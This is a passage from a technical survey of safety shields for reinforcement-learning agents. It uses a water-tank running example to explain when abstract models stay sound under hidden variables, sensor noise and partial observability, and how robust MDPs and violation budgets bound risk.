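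A model can also cover every measured change and still miss a violation between measurements. In a different tank, a pump delivers 2 litres in the first half of every second, and an automatic drain removes 1 or 2 litres in the second half. A model built from readings taken once a second has the level rising by 0 or 1 litre each time. With the valve open at level 98, the model therefore gives a next level of 98 or 99, and both appear safe. But the tank reaches 100 litres halfway through the second and overflows.

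Reissig and colleagues handle this by tightening the specification so that meeting it at the sampled moments guarantees meeting the original in continuous time. Here, requiring a level of at most 97 at the start of any second in which the valve is open would be enough. The tank of Alshiekh and colleagues needs no such margin if the stated ranges hold at every instant. The level never falls while the valve is open and never rises while it is closed, so between two readings it stays between the two measured values.

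**Whether a state is safe depends only on x.** This condition fails if the tank has an inspection port at the 95-litre mark and the model omits whether its cap is on. At level 96, the tank is safe with the cap on but floods the cellar with the cap off. The induction still shows that the level stays in W, but membership of W no longer implies safety.

The fix is to count x as unsafe if any h in H(x) makes it unsafe. The safe levels then end at 94, and the highest level at which the agent may open the valve drops to 88, because 88 + 6 = 94. Reissig and colleagues build this rule into their definition of an abstract specification, which accepts a sequence of abstract states only if every corresponding real sequence is acceptable.

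**The shield can determine x.** It can compute some of x without a sensor. For example, it can work out how long the valve must keep its setting by counting the seconds since the last switch. But the level comes from a gauge. If the gauge can be wrong by 1 litre in either direction, a real level of 94 may read 93. The shield then allows opening, and the level can reach 94 + 6 = 100. Similarly, a real level of 3 may read 4, and closing can then empty the tank. An action is safe only if it is safe for every level compatible with the reading, so the agent may open only at readings up to 92 and close only at readings of 5 or more.

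The replacement can fail if the modeler instead puts the sensor's error into the model's transitions, as if the level itself were jumping about. Reissig and colleagues show this with a four-state example in which a sensor confuses two states, b and c. To reach the target, the controller should send command 1 in b and command 0 in c. If the modeler adds the confusion to the transitions, a step towards one of the two states may end in the other, but the controller still reads the state correctly and sends the right command. With the real sensor, the system can stay in c forever while the controller reads b and keeps sending command 1.

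**The agent has the same actions whatever h is.** At level 1, with the valve closed and free to move, the shield has to open the valve. Suppose a service technician can lock the valve in position and the model omits the lock. With the valve locked shut, the level can fall from 1 to 0. The model contains that transition because the level may fall whenever the valve stays closed. Every real trace is therefore a trace of the model, but the shield fails because the only action it allows is unavailable. Condition (i) of the feedback refinement relation rules out this case, but trace inclusion does not.

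Treating the lock as environment nondeterminism, along with the flows, restores soundness but leaves the shield with no winning states. The environment could lock the valve shut and drain the tank, or lock it open and flood it. The model would need a limit on how long the lock can last.

**The environment may choose after the agent has acted.** A drone hovers in a gap one cell wide between two walls. Every second, a gust pushes it one cell east or one cell west, and the drone can steer one cell in either direction. If it sees the gust first, it steers the opposite way and stays where it is. If it has to steer first, the gust may push the same way, and the drone hits a wall. The two cases differ only in the order of the choices:

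```
for every gust there is a safe action      true
there is an action safe for every gust     false
```

If the drone has no wind sensor, a model in which the shield observes the gust before choosing an action is unsound, because the winning strategy uses information that the real shield never receives. Placing the gust after the action when the drone does have a wind sensor does not compromise safety, but it makes the specification unrealizable in the model even though the drone could stay safe.

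As with the tank's outflow, the opponent moves last because the agent cannot see the coming value, not because real wind reacts to steering.

In each round of Alshiekh and colleagues' game, the environment reveals a label before the agent acts. This order is right as long as the label describes the present state. Including the next second's gust in the label would assume that the drone can sense the gust in advance.

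### Hidden variables with a memory

None of these premises restricts how the hidden variable changes from one step to the next. The proof requires hₜ to lie in H(xₜ) at every step, but hₜ can take a new value each time or stay constant.

The extreme case is the household whose outflow is fixed forever at either 0 or 1 litre a second. Its outflow is always in the assumed range, so the folded set always contains the next level. The specification still concerns only the level and the valve, which the shield has access to, and the valve responds the same way for either outflow. Although the outflow is fixed before the agent acts, the shield has no access to its value, and the model allows both outcomes after every action.

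With the valve closed for three seconds, the folded model allows 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sequences of outflows, from 0, 0, 0 to 1, 1, 1. The real household can produce only two of these. Correlation over time only removes real traces, so the remaining ones are still a subset of the model's. The closing threshold of 4 is not too strict for a shield that has no information about the household, because the sequence 1, 1, 1 drains 3 litres.

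This holds only for purely set-valued models, because in an averaged model, correlation over time can still make the estimated risk wrong. The range must also cover any effect that builds up over time. For example, if mains pressure rises slowly overnight, the inflow in the last second before morning must still be at most 2 litres.

### Which properties carry over

A trace property, such as the tank's four-line specification, is a requirement on single runs. A system satisfies it if all its traces do. Such properties carry over from the shielded model to the shielded real system because every trace of the real system under the shield is also a trace of the shielded model. Reissig and colleagues prove this for any set of sequences, including some that linear temporal logic cannot express, such as a requirement that applies only at even-numbered steps.

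Claims about what the agent can enforce also carry over from the model to the real system. Alur and colleagues use a logic that can express that certain agents can make a statement true whatever the others do. They prove that alternating simulation holds between two systems exactly when every formula about those agents' abilities that is true in the first is also true in the second. So if the agent can keep the tank's level between 40 and 60 litres in the model, it can do so in reality.

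A behaviour that is possible in the folded model may not be possible in the real system. In the model, the level can rise by 6 litres in three seconds, but the real level cannot rise that fast if the inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres a second. An engineer who used the model to show that a high-water alarm will go off during a test could be wrong, because the run that triggers it may exist only in the model.

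The same problem affects secrecy requirements, which compare several runs. Suppose nobody watching the water level should be able to tell whether the residents are at home. Then for every run with someone at home, there must be a run with the same levels in which the house is empty. A model that records whether anyone is at home but treats the taps as nondeterministic meets this requirement, because the outflow can be 0 or 1 litre a second in either case, so any sequence of levels could come from an empty house. In the real house only people turn on taps, so a falling level reveals that someone is in. Every real run is still a run of the model, but the matching run with an empty house may exist only in the model.

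Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, introduced the term hyperproperty for requirements on whole sets of traces, and gave secure information flow as an example that no trace property can express. It is well known that refining part of a program can break such a requirement. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) describes a program whose threads share a stack, a data structure that returns the most recently added item first. With an idealised stack, where each operation happens in a single instant, no scheduler can guarantee that a public variable ends up equal to a secret one. A realistic concurrent stack refines the idealised one, meaning that any safety property of the program's state still holds after the exchange. But a scheduler can now time the remaining operations so that the public variable receives the secret value.

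Some hyperproperties do carry over. *Whither Programs as Specifications* (2019) identifies the subset-closed ones, which remain true of a set of traces when some of the traces are removed. For example, if "any two runs that start at the same level and use the same valve commands are at most 30 litres apart after ten seconds" holds for every pair of runs in the model, it holds for every pair in a smaller set. A requirement that a further run exists carries over only under extra conditions, because the smaller set may lack that run. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025), for instance, uses two conditions that together imply that a system does not leak secrets, and requires an implementation to inherit both from the abstract design.

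### Liveness and fairness

A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, such as the tank reaching 90 litres. Like a safety property, it is a property of single traces. If a controller achieves it on every infinite trace the model allows, it also achieves it in the real tank, because the real tank's traces are a subset of the model's.

The real system must keep running, however. *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation* (2021) notes that forward simulation, a way of matching an implementation to its specification step by step, does not preserve liveness in general. A system can match its specification at every step and then halt before doing something it was required to do eventually. In the folded model, one second of real time corresponds to one step, and the premise about available actions ensures that there is always a next step. Reissig and colleagues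 guard against the same problem by defining a system's behaviour to include runs that get stuck, so a halted run must also satisfy the specification.

Liveness thus carries over in principle, but the agent often cannot achieve it in a folded model. If the tank starts at level 50 and the valve stays open, the opponent can keep both inflow and outflow at 1 litre a second forever, so the level never changes. No real household runs its taps forever, but the folded model cannot express this. The outflow may be 1 at any moment, so the model has to allow one more second of steady level after any number of such seconds. Since it accepts every infinite trace whose finite beginnings it accepts, it also accepts the trace in which the level stays at 50 forever.

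The standard remedy is a fairness assumption, which excludes infinite traces in which something that should keep happening stops. For the tank, the assumption could be that the level keeps rising while the valve is open, with pauses of any finite length between rises. The agent can then reach 90 litres by leaving the valve open, because the level needs to rise by only 40 litres and never falls in the meantime.

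The assumption becomes another premise about the real environment, and it is hard to test because it has no time limit. It might still be true after a week without a rise. An assumption with a time limit is easier to check. For example, the assumption could be that the level rises by at least 1 litre in every hour with the valve open. The tank would then go from 50 to 90 litres within 40 hours, and a single hour without a rise would refute the assumption. But the shield model would have to count the seconds since the last rise, which multiplies its states by up to 3,600.

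## What the worst case costs, and tracking the hidden variable instead

Folding keeps a shield sound by giving the opponent every move the real environment can make. It often adds moves the environment cannot make, and guarding against these can make the shield block safe actions. In some models, the agent has no safe actions left. A shield can allow some of these actions again by tracking information about the omitted variable, but this requires assumptions that folding does not need.

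### Behaviour that only the model can show

A run is spurious if the model allows it but the real system cannot produce it. Suppose the tank's inflow with the valve open is constant, at either 1 or 2 litres a second, and the engineers do not know which. The outflow still varies between 0 and 1. In the folded model, the level can rise by 2 litres in one second and stay the same in the next. The real tank cannot do this, because a rise of 2 requires an inflow of 2 and staying the same requires an inflow of 1.

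This extra freedom is harmless as long as the inflow is unknown. The limit of 93 is then correct, because a real tank with a constant inflow of 2 can also gain 6 litres in three seconds.

The folded shield is stricter than necessary when the inflow is actually 1. Three seconds of filling then add at most 3 litres, so opening the valve is safe up to 96. A valve that is already open and free to move could also stay open at 98, where the folded shield closes it. The folded model can't use this information because it allows the inflow to return to 2 at any second.

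A shield without a flow meter has to work out the inflow from the level. With the valve open, each change of level has the following explanations:

| Change in one second | Possible combinations | Inflow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | inflow 1, outflow 1 | 1 |
| +1 | inflow 1, outflow 0, or inflow 2, outflow 1 | 1 or 2 |
| +2 | inflow 2, outflow 0 | 2 |

One second with the valve open and no rise in the level establishes that the inflow is 1, but this only happens while someone is drawing water at the full rate. If the residents are away, the level rises by 1 litre every second the valve is open, and no number of such seconds rules out an inflow of 2 with an outflow of 1. Seconds with the valve closed reveal nothing about the inflow. The shield also needs memory, since the evidence may come an hour before the agent wants to open the valve at 96.

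If the inflow is not constant, the higher limit is dangerous. Suppose mains pressure is low at noon, the level stays the same for one second, and the shield raises its limit to 96. At night the inflow increases to 2. The agent opens the valve at 96 and the level reaches 98 after one second, which proves that the inflow is no longer 1. But the valve must stay open for two more seconds, and the tank can overflow in the first.

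For states outside the winning region, Könighofer and colleagues recommend either using a fallback, such as braking or landing, or restricting the agent to the safest available action. The tank has no useful fallback here because the valve cannot move. The folded shield would not have let the agent open the valve at 96 in the first place.

### Two experiments with a delivery drone

Assuming the worst case reduces the tank's operating range by 3 litres. It may also reduce a learning agent's reward. Könighofer and colleagues compared agents trained with and without a pre-shield in two demonstrations with a drone that delivers packages on a grid.

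In the first, the drone had to avoid buildings and a second drone. The shield used the adversarial model of the second drone described earlier, so the guarantee held no matter how that drone flew. The agent received a reward for reaching the target, a penalty for violating safety and a small penalty for each step. On average over five runs, the shielded agent learned to deliver the package in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed, and it never violated safety. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and reached a similar expected reward.

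The worst-case assumption therefore reduced performance little, if at all, as far as the results of this task show. But the experiment did not measure this reduction directly, because it did not include a shield with a more realistic model of the second drone, which might have allowed shorter routes.

The second demonstration replaced the other drone with wind. Each cell had its own wind direction, and at each step the wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone. Each shield allowed an action if, with the safest possible behaviour afterwards, the probability of hitting a building within 20 steps was at most the shield's threshold, which was 0, 0.03 or 0.05. Over those 20 steps, the shield with a threshold of 0 is as strict as one that models the wind as nondeterministic.

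The unshielded agent learned the shortest and narrowest route, which carried a relatively high risk of a crash. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, the agent still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them. With a threshold of 0, it flew all the way around a building and earned a lower reward. Lower thresholds led to fewer violations, as expected. Surprisingly, both shields that allowed some risk led to faster learning and higher rewards than the strict shield or no shield.

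These thresholds limit the risk of each action, but not of a whole flight. An agent could take an action with a 5% risk, survive, and find the same action allowed at the next step. After 20 such actions, the probability of at least one crash would be about 64%. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge this problem and accept it, because a shield that tracked past risks would be harder to compute and would block actions over dangers the agent had already survived.

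### Models that leave no safe action

Assuming the worst case sometimes makes the specification unrealizable. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of sensor and actuator failures. A model without failures is too optimistic, but one in which the sensors may always fail is too pessimistic to yield a useful shield.

A small enough tank reaches this point. Suppose it overflows at 7 litres instead of 100, with the same flows and valve rule. The safe levels are 1 to 6. Three seconds of filling can add 6 litres, so opening the valve may cause an overflow even at level 1. If the agent keeps the valve closed, the tank may run dry, so the winning region is empty.

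Yet a real tank of this size could run safely forever if its inflow were known to be 1 litre a second. The agent could open the valve at levels up to 3 and close it at levels of 4 or more. With the folded flows, the smallest tank that has a shield overflows at 8 litres.

A coarse grid can have the same effect. In the master's thesis *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems* (Aalborg University, 2022), Brorholt studies an agent that must travel a distance of 1 within 1 unit of time. A fast move covers 0.17 in 0.05 units of time, a slow move covers 0.10 in 0.12, and each of these numbers can be off by up to 0.04. Always moving fast is safe, because eight fast moves cover at least 1.04 and take at most 0.72.

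Brorholt divides distance and time into squares and computes the shield from the squares, without recording where inside a square the agent is. The opponent can choose that position again after every move. With squares 0.1 or 0.05 wide, the shield finds no safe action at the start. At a width of 0.1, a fast move may advance the agent by only one square of distance while using at least one square of time, so the time can run out before the agent arrives.

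Of the widths Brorholt compares, 0.02 is the widest that allows any action at the start, and it requires 3,600 squares, compared with 144 at 0.1. *Counterexample-guided Planning* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2012) describes the general difficulty for games that also include chance. A useful abstraction must be fine enough to preserve some winning strategy but coarse enough to compute with.

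### Explaining why a shield does not exist

When synthesis fails, the engineer needs to know whether the environment is really that dangerous or the model is merely too generous to the opponent. The opponent's winning strategy contains the answer, but as an automaton it may be too large to read. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, search for short ways in which the environment can force a violation. They write out the specification for k steps, starting with k = 1, and ask a solver whether one of two statements holds:

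```
fixed sequence:
   there are environment moves e₀, e₁, …, eₖ₋₁ such that
   for all agent moves a₀, a₁, …, aₖ₋₁ the specification fails

moves that react to the agent:
   there is e₀ such that for all a₀
   there is e₁ such that for all a₁ … the specification fails
```

In one of their examples, the environment chooses a whole number x at each step and the agent chooses a whole number y. If x is below 2, the next y must be above 1. If x is at least 2, the current y must be below x. The environment can always win by playing 1 and then 2, because the agent's second y must then be above 1 and below 2, and no whole number is.

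Fixed sequences are easy to understand, but some unrealizable specifications have none. The second search, for reactive moves, always succeeds for an unrealizable safety specification if k is large enough, but it is much slower. On Rodríguez and colleagues' benchmarks, their faster method took a few seconds to prepare and then under 14 seconds to search for a fixed sequence over 100 steps. Searching for reactive moves over just 10 steps took about 6 to 90 minutes.

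Rodríguez and colleagues apply the two kinds of explanation to a drone in turbulence. The fixed sequence pushes the drone into an obstacle whatever the drone does, which shows that the modelled turbulence is too strong for it. In the reactive explanation, the drone recovers from one gust, and then a stronger gust from the opposite direction causes the crash. Rodríguez and colleagues blame this crash on the specification because it allows the turbulence to change direction from one step to the next, which they consider unrealistic. The solver cannot make this judgement, because it requires knowing how quickly real turbulence can change direction.

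They also suggest searching for violations in which the environment's values change as little as possible. If a smooth violation exists, forbidding sudden changes will not make the specification realizable. With the 7-litre tank, for example, the opponent can win with a constant inflow of 2 by setting the outflow to 0 whenever the valve is open and to 1 whenever it is closed. For a shield to exist, the engineer therefore has to establish that the inflow is 1, not only that it is constant.

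### Adding detail where the opponent cheats

*Counterexample-guided Control* (Henzinger, Jhala and Majumdar, 2003) automates the step from a spurious failure to a better model. The method starts with a coarse abstraction and adds detail only when the controller loses for a reason that does not exist in the detailed system. Similar methods already existed for verification, where a counterexample to a safety property is a single run. In control, a counterexample is a strategy for the opponent, with a branch for every way the controller might respond.

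Dahrendorf's seminar paper on this work, *Summary* (2008), describes the procedure for safety games. Each abstract state stands for a group of detailed states. The controller may use a move in an abstract state only if the move is available in every detailed state of the group, but the opponent may use any move available in at least one. If the controller wins under these rules, it also wins the detailed game.

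If the controller loses, the algorithm writes the opponent's strategy as a tree and works backwards from the failures. At each node it keeps only the detailed states from which the opponent can carry out the rest of the strategy. If any initial state survives, the failure is genuine. Otherwise it is spurious, and the algorithm splits the groups to separate the states where the opponent's strategy works from those where it does not, then solves the game again. This process always ends for finite games but may not for infinite ones.

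Suppose a detailed model of the 7-litre tank records a supply setting that determines the inflow. The setting starts at 1 and never changes. The coarse game omits the setting, so the opponent wins by using an inflow of 2. Working backwards, the algorithm finds that this strategy needs a setting of 2, which no initial state has. It then splits the groups of states by setting until the agent wins.

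The algorithm restores only as much of the omitted variable as it needs to decide who wins. This saves states but does not necessarily give the agent more freedom. In the 100-litre tank example, the agent already wins the folded game, so the search stops immediately. The limit for opening the valve therefore stays at 93, even if the detailed model fixes the inflow at 1.

Refinement requires a detailed model of how the omitted variable behaves, because otherwise nothing can show that the opponent's strategy is spurious, whereas folding requires only the variable's possible effects. Refinement also requires the shield to tell the split states apart when it runs. In the example it can, because the setting is always 1. If the setting could be either 1 or 2 and nothing measured it, the refined strategy would depend on a value that the shield does not receive, and the proof of safety would no longer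 apply.

### Tracking every state that fits the observations

A shield can work without measuring a hidden variable if it keeps a list of the values the variable could still have. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent receives an observation instead of the full state. Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023) combine POMDPs with deep reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*.

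An agent that knew all the probabilities could maintain a belief, a probability distribution over the states it might be in. Carr and colleagues keep only the belief support, the set of states to which the belief gives a positive probability. If B is the current set, the agent takes action a and then observes z, the new set is

```
B′ = { s′ : s′ can follow some s in B under action a,
            and s′ can produce the observation z }
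```

For the tank, each possible state is a pair of level and inflow. If the level is 50 and the inflow is constant but unknown, B contains (50, 1) and (50, 2). If the level is 51 after one second with the valve open, B contains (51, 1) and (51, 2). If the level is still 51 a second later, only (51, 1) remains, and the higher limit of 96 applies from then on.

The positions in the safety game are now sets of states. The shield allows an action only if every set that could result is winning, meaning that some policy can keep the system safe from there without knowing which state in the set is the true one. Carr and colleagues rely on an earlier proof that whether a belief is winning depends only on its support (the states with nonzero probability), so the shield doesn't need to know how likely each state is.

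Folding is the same calculation, except that it resets the set of possible hidden values to all of H(x) at every step, whatever the last reading showed. If the real inflow can switch between 1 and 2 at any second, the reset loses nothing, because the tracked set also returns to both values every time. Tracking helps only to the extent that past readings restrict the values the hidden variable can take later.

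Tracking the hidden variable makes the game larger, because each position must record a set of possible states, and a model with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets. The tank's game grows much less than this because the shield observes the level and the valve, so only the inflow is uncertain. Each abstract state needs three versions, for inflow 1, inflow 2 and either, which makes about 1,800 positions instead of 600. A hidden variable with ten values could need up to 1,023 versions of each abstract state.

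### Shielding a partially blind agent

Carr and colleagues tested their shields on six grid worlds. In two, a robot with unreliable movement had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. In two others it had to avoid moving robots, in a fifth it had to intercept an opponent, and in the last it collected valuable rocks. Computing each shield took no more than a few minutes. They trained agents with several learning algorithms, and counted violations for one called REINFORCE. An episode could contain at most one violation, and the figures are averages over the six worlds, across 5,000 episodes:

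| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

Giving the agent the belief support without a shield did not make it safe. The belief support is the set of states the system may be in now, but an agent that has never crashed still has to learn which actions lead to a crash. The shield also helped learning in some worlds. In one world with hazards, an agent choosing actions at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, it could not crash and reached the goal after about 47 steps.

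The benefit was small in a world called Evade, where the shield seldom restricted the agent and the collisions it prevented were very unlikely anyway. But Evade also shows another advantage of tracking. At one point the shield blocked moves to the south and east, and the agent used a scan action that narrowed down where the other robot might be. Scanning would be pointless in the folded model, which does not retain the result. The tank's agent could do something similar by opening the valve at a low level while someone is running a bath.

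The shield needs what Carr and colleagues call a partial model, which contains the states, observations and possible transitions but not the probabilities. If the specification only forbids certain states, this model just has to be conservative. If the agent must also be able to reach a goal, Carr and colleagues require the model to contain exactly the real transitions, because a transition that exists only in the model might be the only route to the goal.

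In both cases, the model must specify how the hidden variable changes. Folding requires the range of the inflow. Tracking also requires a complete list of the possible transitions between inflow values. If that list omits a night-time switch from 1 to 2, the shield gives the false confidence described above.

*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) reduces the size of the calculation by splitting the model into parts and computing a shield for each. In its example, a grid with five hazards is divided into four quadrants. An action can carry the robot one or two cells, so each quadrant's model also includes the outside cells that the robot can reach in one move. When the robot enters one of these cells, it stays there in that quadrant's model, and another part takes over. The shields share information about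 where the robot may be. The paper reports safe learning in environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier model-based methods could handle. Splitting the model only addresses its size, and the shields still need the list of possible transitions.

### One environment out of several

A model whose hidden variable stays constant has a simpler structure than a general POMDP. In *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, Raskin and Sankur (2014) study MDPs with several transition functions over the same states and actions. One of these functions applies for the whole run, but the controller does not know which. The tank would have one environment with an inflow of 1 and another with an inflow of 2, and the outflow would vary at random in both.

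Because the environment never changes during a run, any environment that an observation rules out stays ruled out. With n environments, the shield can rule out at most n − 1. In a general POMDP, the set of possible states can grow again after shrinking, for example when a robot that the agent has just located moves out of view.

The model also contains probabilities, which set-based tracking lacks. Suppose the outflow is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently each second. If the inflow is 1, the chance that the level rises in every one of ten seconds of filling is 1 in 1,024. The set-based model has no such figure, because its opponent can leave the taps closed forever. But if this run does occur, the probabilities do not help identify the inflow, because ten rises of exactly 1 litre are just as unlikely with an inflow of 2, where they require an outflow of 1 in all ten seconds.

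A strategy in such a model can be required to do well in every environment, or only on average, with each environment weighted by a prior probability. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (2026) treats both requirements. The average is too weak for a shield that must be safe whichever inflow the house has, because if the prior makes an inflow of 2 very unlikely, a strategy can do well on average and still be seriously dangerous in houses with that inflow.

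Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025) extend the range of goals to parity objectives, which can express liveness as well as safety, in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) combines several possible environments with incomplete observation of the state.

All these models assume that the list of environments is complete and that the environment stays the same throughout a run. If a house has an inflow of 1.5, neither of the two tank models describes it. Treating the whole range from 1 to 2 as nondeterminism covers this case without a list, and still works if the inflow changes during the run.

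### Estimating hidden parameters while the system runs

When the hidden quantity is a number that can take any value in a range, listing the environments is not practical. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) instead keeps bounds on it and tightens them as the agent gathers data. In one example, a train's controller requests an acceleration u, but the actual acceleration is

```
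a = θu + φ
```

where θ is positive and both θ and φ are unknown constants. The engineer proves safety in advance for bounds that have no numerical values yet. During operation, statistical inference supplies the values, and the shield uses them to decide which actions to allow.

The proof method requires that tighter bounds can only make the shield more permissive. Otherwise, new information might cause the shield to reclassify a safe state as unsafe when it was too late to leave. The tank meets this requirement because the agent may open the valve at any whole-litre level below 100 − 3b, where b is an upper bound on the inflow in litres per second. The highest permitted level is therefore 93 litres for b = 2, 95 for b = 1.5 and 96 for b = 1.

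The tank's shield could obtain b without statistics. The inflow equals the rise in level plus the outflow, and the outflow is at most 1, so if the level rises by half a litre in one second, a constant inflow is at most 1.5. If the gauge is noisy, the shield has to estimate the rise from many readings, and any bound it derives has some chance of being wrong. The guarantee then depends on that chance and on assumptions about the noise. Folding the full range of inflows requires no such assumptions.

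*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) also infers hidden parameters while the system runs and uses the estimates in the shield. The experiments use two simulated robots, Point and Car, and compare the method with six other safe-learning algorithms. Unlike the adaptive shield, some of the comparison agents receive the true parameters as an input, which shows how well an agent could do if inference were perfect.

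A shield can also adapt to changes in the safety requirement rather than in the environment's behaviour. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) prepare a shield in advance for a family of requirements and adjust it as a robot discovers new obstacles. This avoids recomputing the shield from scratch, which could take too long to keep the robot safe. But discovering a wall gives no information about how strongly the wheels will slip, so a robot with unknown traction would still need either worst-case bounds on the slip or a way to estimate it.

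## Replacing single probabilities by sets of probabilities

Assuming the worst case can leave an agent with no safe action, as it did in the 7-litre tank. Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, raise this objection to shields that tolerate no risk. Even rare events can have this effect, as in one of the test worlds in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A robot moves on a 15 by 15 grid with bombs in some cells. It makes its chosen move with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.1 it makes one of the four others.

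If the shield model drops these probabilities, the opponent can make the robot slip at every step and steer it onto a bomb. The only winning cells are then the "medic" cells, where the robot never slips, and any cells separated from the bombs by walls or medic cells. Yet four slips in a row in one particular direction have a probability of about 1 in 2.6 million. A shield for this world therefore has to keep the probabilities and allow a small risk.

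### One distribution for each hidden value

When the model keeps probabilities, each value of the omitted variable h contributes a probability distribution over next states, rather than just some possible next states. The folded model therefore collects a set of distributions.

Suppose an open valve lets in 1 or 2 litres each second with equal probability. Residents at home draw 0 or 1 litre each second, also with equal probability, and residents who are away draw nothing. The shield model omits whether anyone is at home.

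| | Residents away | Residents at home |
|---|---|---|
| Valve open, level unchanged | 0 | ¼ |
| Valve open, level rises by 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Valve open, level rises by 2 | ½ | ¼ |
| Valve closed, level unchanged | 1 | ½ |
| Valve closed, level falls by 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Overflow after opening at 94 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Running dry after closing at 3 | 0 | 1/8 |

The last two rows give the probabilities of three 2-litre rises in a row and of three falls in a row.

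An empty house is the worse case for overflowing and an occupied house for running dry, so no single column is safe to use everywhere. An average of the two is not safe either. With equal weights, the probability of a 2-litre rise is 3/8, and the estimated risk of opening at 94 is about 5%. The real risk while the residents are away is 12.5%. The folded model therefore keeps both distributions. In general, it allows the set

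```
U(x, a) = { P(· | x, h, a) : h in H(x) }
```

where P(· | x, h, a) is the real distribution of the next abstract state when the hidden value is h.

### Robust and interval MDPs

A model of this form is a robust MDP, an MDP in which each action has a set of possible transition distributions instead of one. The opponent now picks a distribution from this set rather than the next state itself, and the next state is then sampled from that distribution.

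An interval MDP is a common special case. It gives each transition probability a lower and an upper bound, and the set contains every distribution within those bounds. For the open valve, the intervals are 0 to ¼ for no change, exactly ½ for a rise of 1, and ¼ to ½ for a rise of 2. These bounds allow only the two distributions in the table and their mixtures. With more hidden values or more outcomes, intervals can also allow distributions that no mixture produces, which keeps the model conservative but makes the opponent stronger.

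The opponent gains nothing by mixing distributions, because the expected value of any quantity under a mixture lies between its lowest and highest expected values under the distributions being mixed. The set U(x, a) therefore also covers a household whose members come and go at random.

To find the lowest risk that the agent can guarantee, engineers repeatedly apply the robust Bellman operator. It takes an estimate β(s) of the violation probability from each state s and returns a new estimate:

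```
(Bβ)(s) = 1                                               if s is unsafe
(Bβ)(s) = min over a, max over μ in 𝒫(s, a),
             of Σ_s′ μ(s′) · β(s′)                        otherwise
```

Here 𝒫(s, a) is the set of distributions for action a in state s. The agent picks the action with the lowest risk, and the opponent picks the distribution with the highest. The smallest β that the operator leaves unchanged gives the exact worst-case risks.

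For example, if the valve is open at level 98 with one second left, the level reaches 100 with probability ½ if the residents are away and ¼ if they are at home, so β is ½. At level 96 with two seconds left, a rise of 2 leads to that state and a rise of 1 is safe, so β is ½ × ½ = ¼. Opening the valve at 94 carries half that risk, the 1/8 in the table.

The safety game from the earlier sections is the case where every distribution puts all its probability on one next state. The maximum is then the value of the worst next state, and the smallest solution β is 0 in the winning region and 1 elsewhere.

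The calculation treats each state separately because the sets are rectangular, meaning that the opponent's choice for one state and action does not restrict its choice for any other. For example, if the agent closes the valve at level 3 and opens it hours later at level 94, the opponent can have the residents at home for the closing and away for the opening. The risk of a violation in at least one of the two manoeuvres is then 1 − (7/8)² ≈ 23%. If the residents were either at home or away throughout, the risk would be at most about 14%. Rectangular sets are safe to use in that case too, because the opponent can still choose the same hidden value every time.

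Modelers can also let the choices for different actions in one state, or even the choices in different states, depend on each other. That would describe the permanently empty house more accurately. But *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that computing optimal robust policies without any form of rectangularity is NP-hard in general, so no known method is efficient for all such models.

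### A budget for violations

Könighofer and colleagues' drone shields limit the risk of each action but not of a whole flight. The shield in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) limits the total risk when the designer knows the MDP's safety-relevant probabilities. It adds to the state a bound on the probability of a future violation. Hamel-De le Court et al. then extended the method to robust MDPs in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which calls this bound the violation budget.

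The budget starts at the tolerated risk p. At each step, the agent picks an action a and also a function v that assigns a budget to every possible next state. With current budget y, the shield accepts the choice if

```
v(s′) ≥ β(s′)   for every s′
max over μ in 𝒫(s, a) of  Σ_s′ μ(s′) · v(s′)  ≤  y
```

The first condition requires every next state to receive a budget at least as large as the unavoidable risk there. The second requires that the average next budget not exceed the current budget, whichever distribution the opponent picks. An agent may also choose at random between several pairs (a, v), in which case the second condition applies to the average over its choices.

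Suppose p is 0.2 and the agent tries to open the valve at level 94. After one second the level will be 94, 95 or 96, with two seconds left before the valve is free again. The tank cannot overflow in that time from 94 or 95, but from 96 the worst-case risk is 0.25, so the agent must reserve at least 0.25 for that level. With the residents away, levels 95 and 96 are equally likely, and the agent can reserve up to 0.15 for level 95, because ½ × 0.25 + ½ × 0.15 = 0.2. Reserving 0.15 for level 94 as well keeps the average below 0.2 when the residents are at home.

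If the level rises by less than 2 litres in the first second, the agent has a budget of 0.15 left. It can open the valve at 94 once more, which leaves 0.05 if the level again rises by less than 2 litres. A third opening would need 0.125, so the shield blocks it, but the agent could still open the valve with probability 0.4 and keep it closed otherwise, since 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.05. If the level rises to 96, the budget goes up to 0.25, but the next two seconds use all of it, even if the tank does not overflow.

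Soundness follows because the expected budget never increases from one step to the next in the real environment, so it is at most p after any number of steps. An unsafe state always has a budget of 1, because β is 1 there. The probability of a violation is therefore at most p, since a higher probability would by itself push the expected budget above p. This bound holds for every strategy of the opponent and for every agent that makes only accepted choices.

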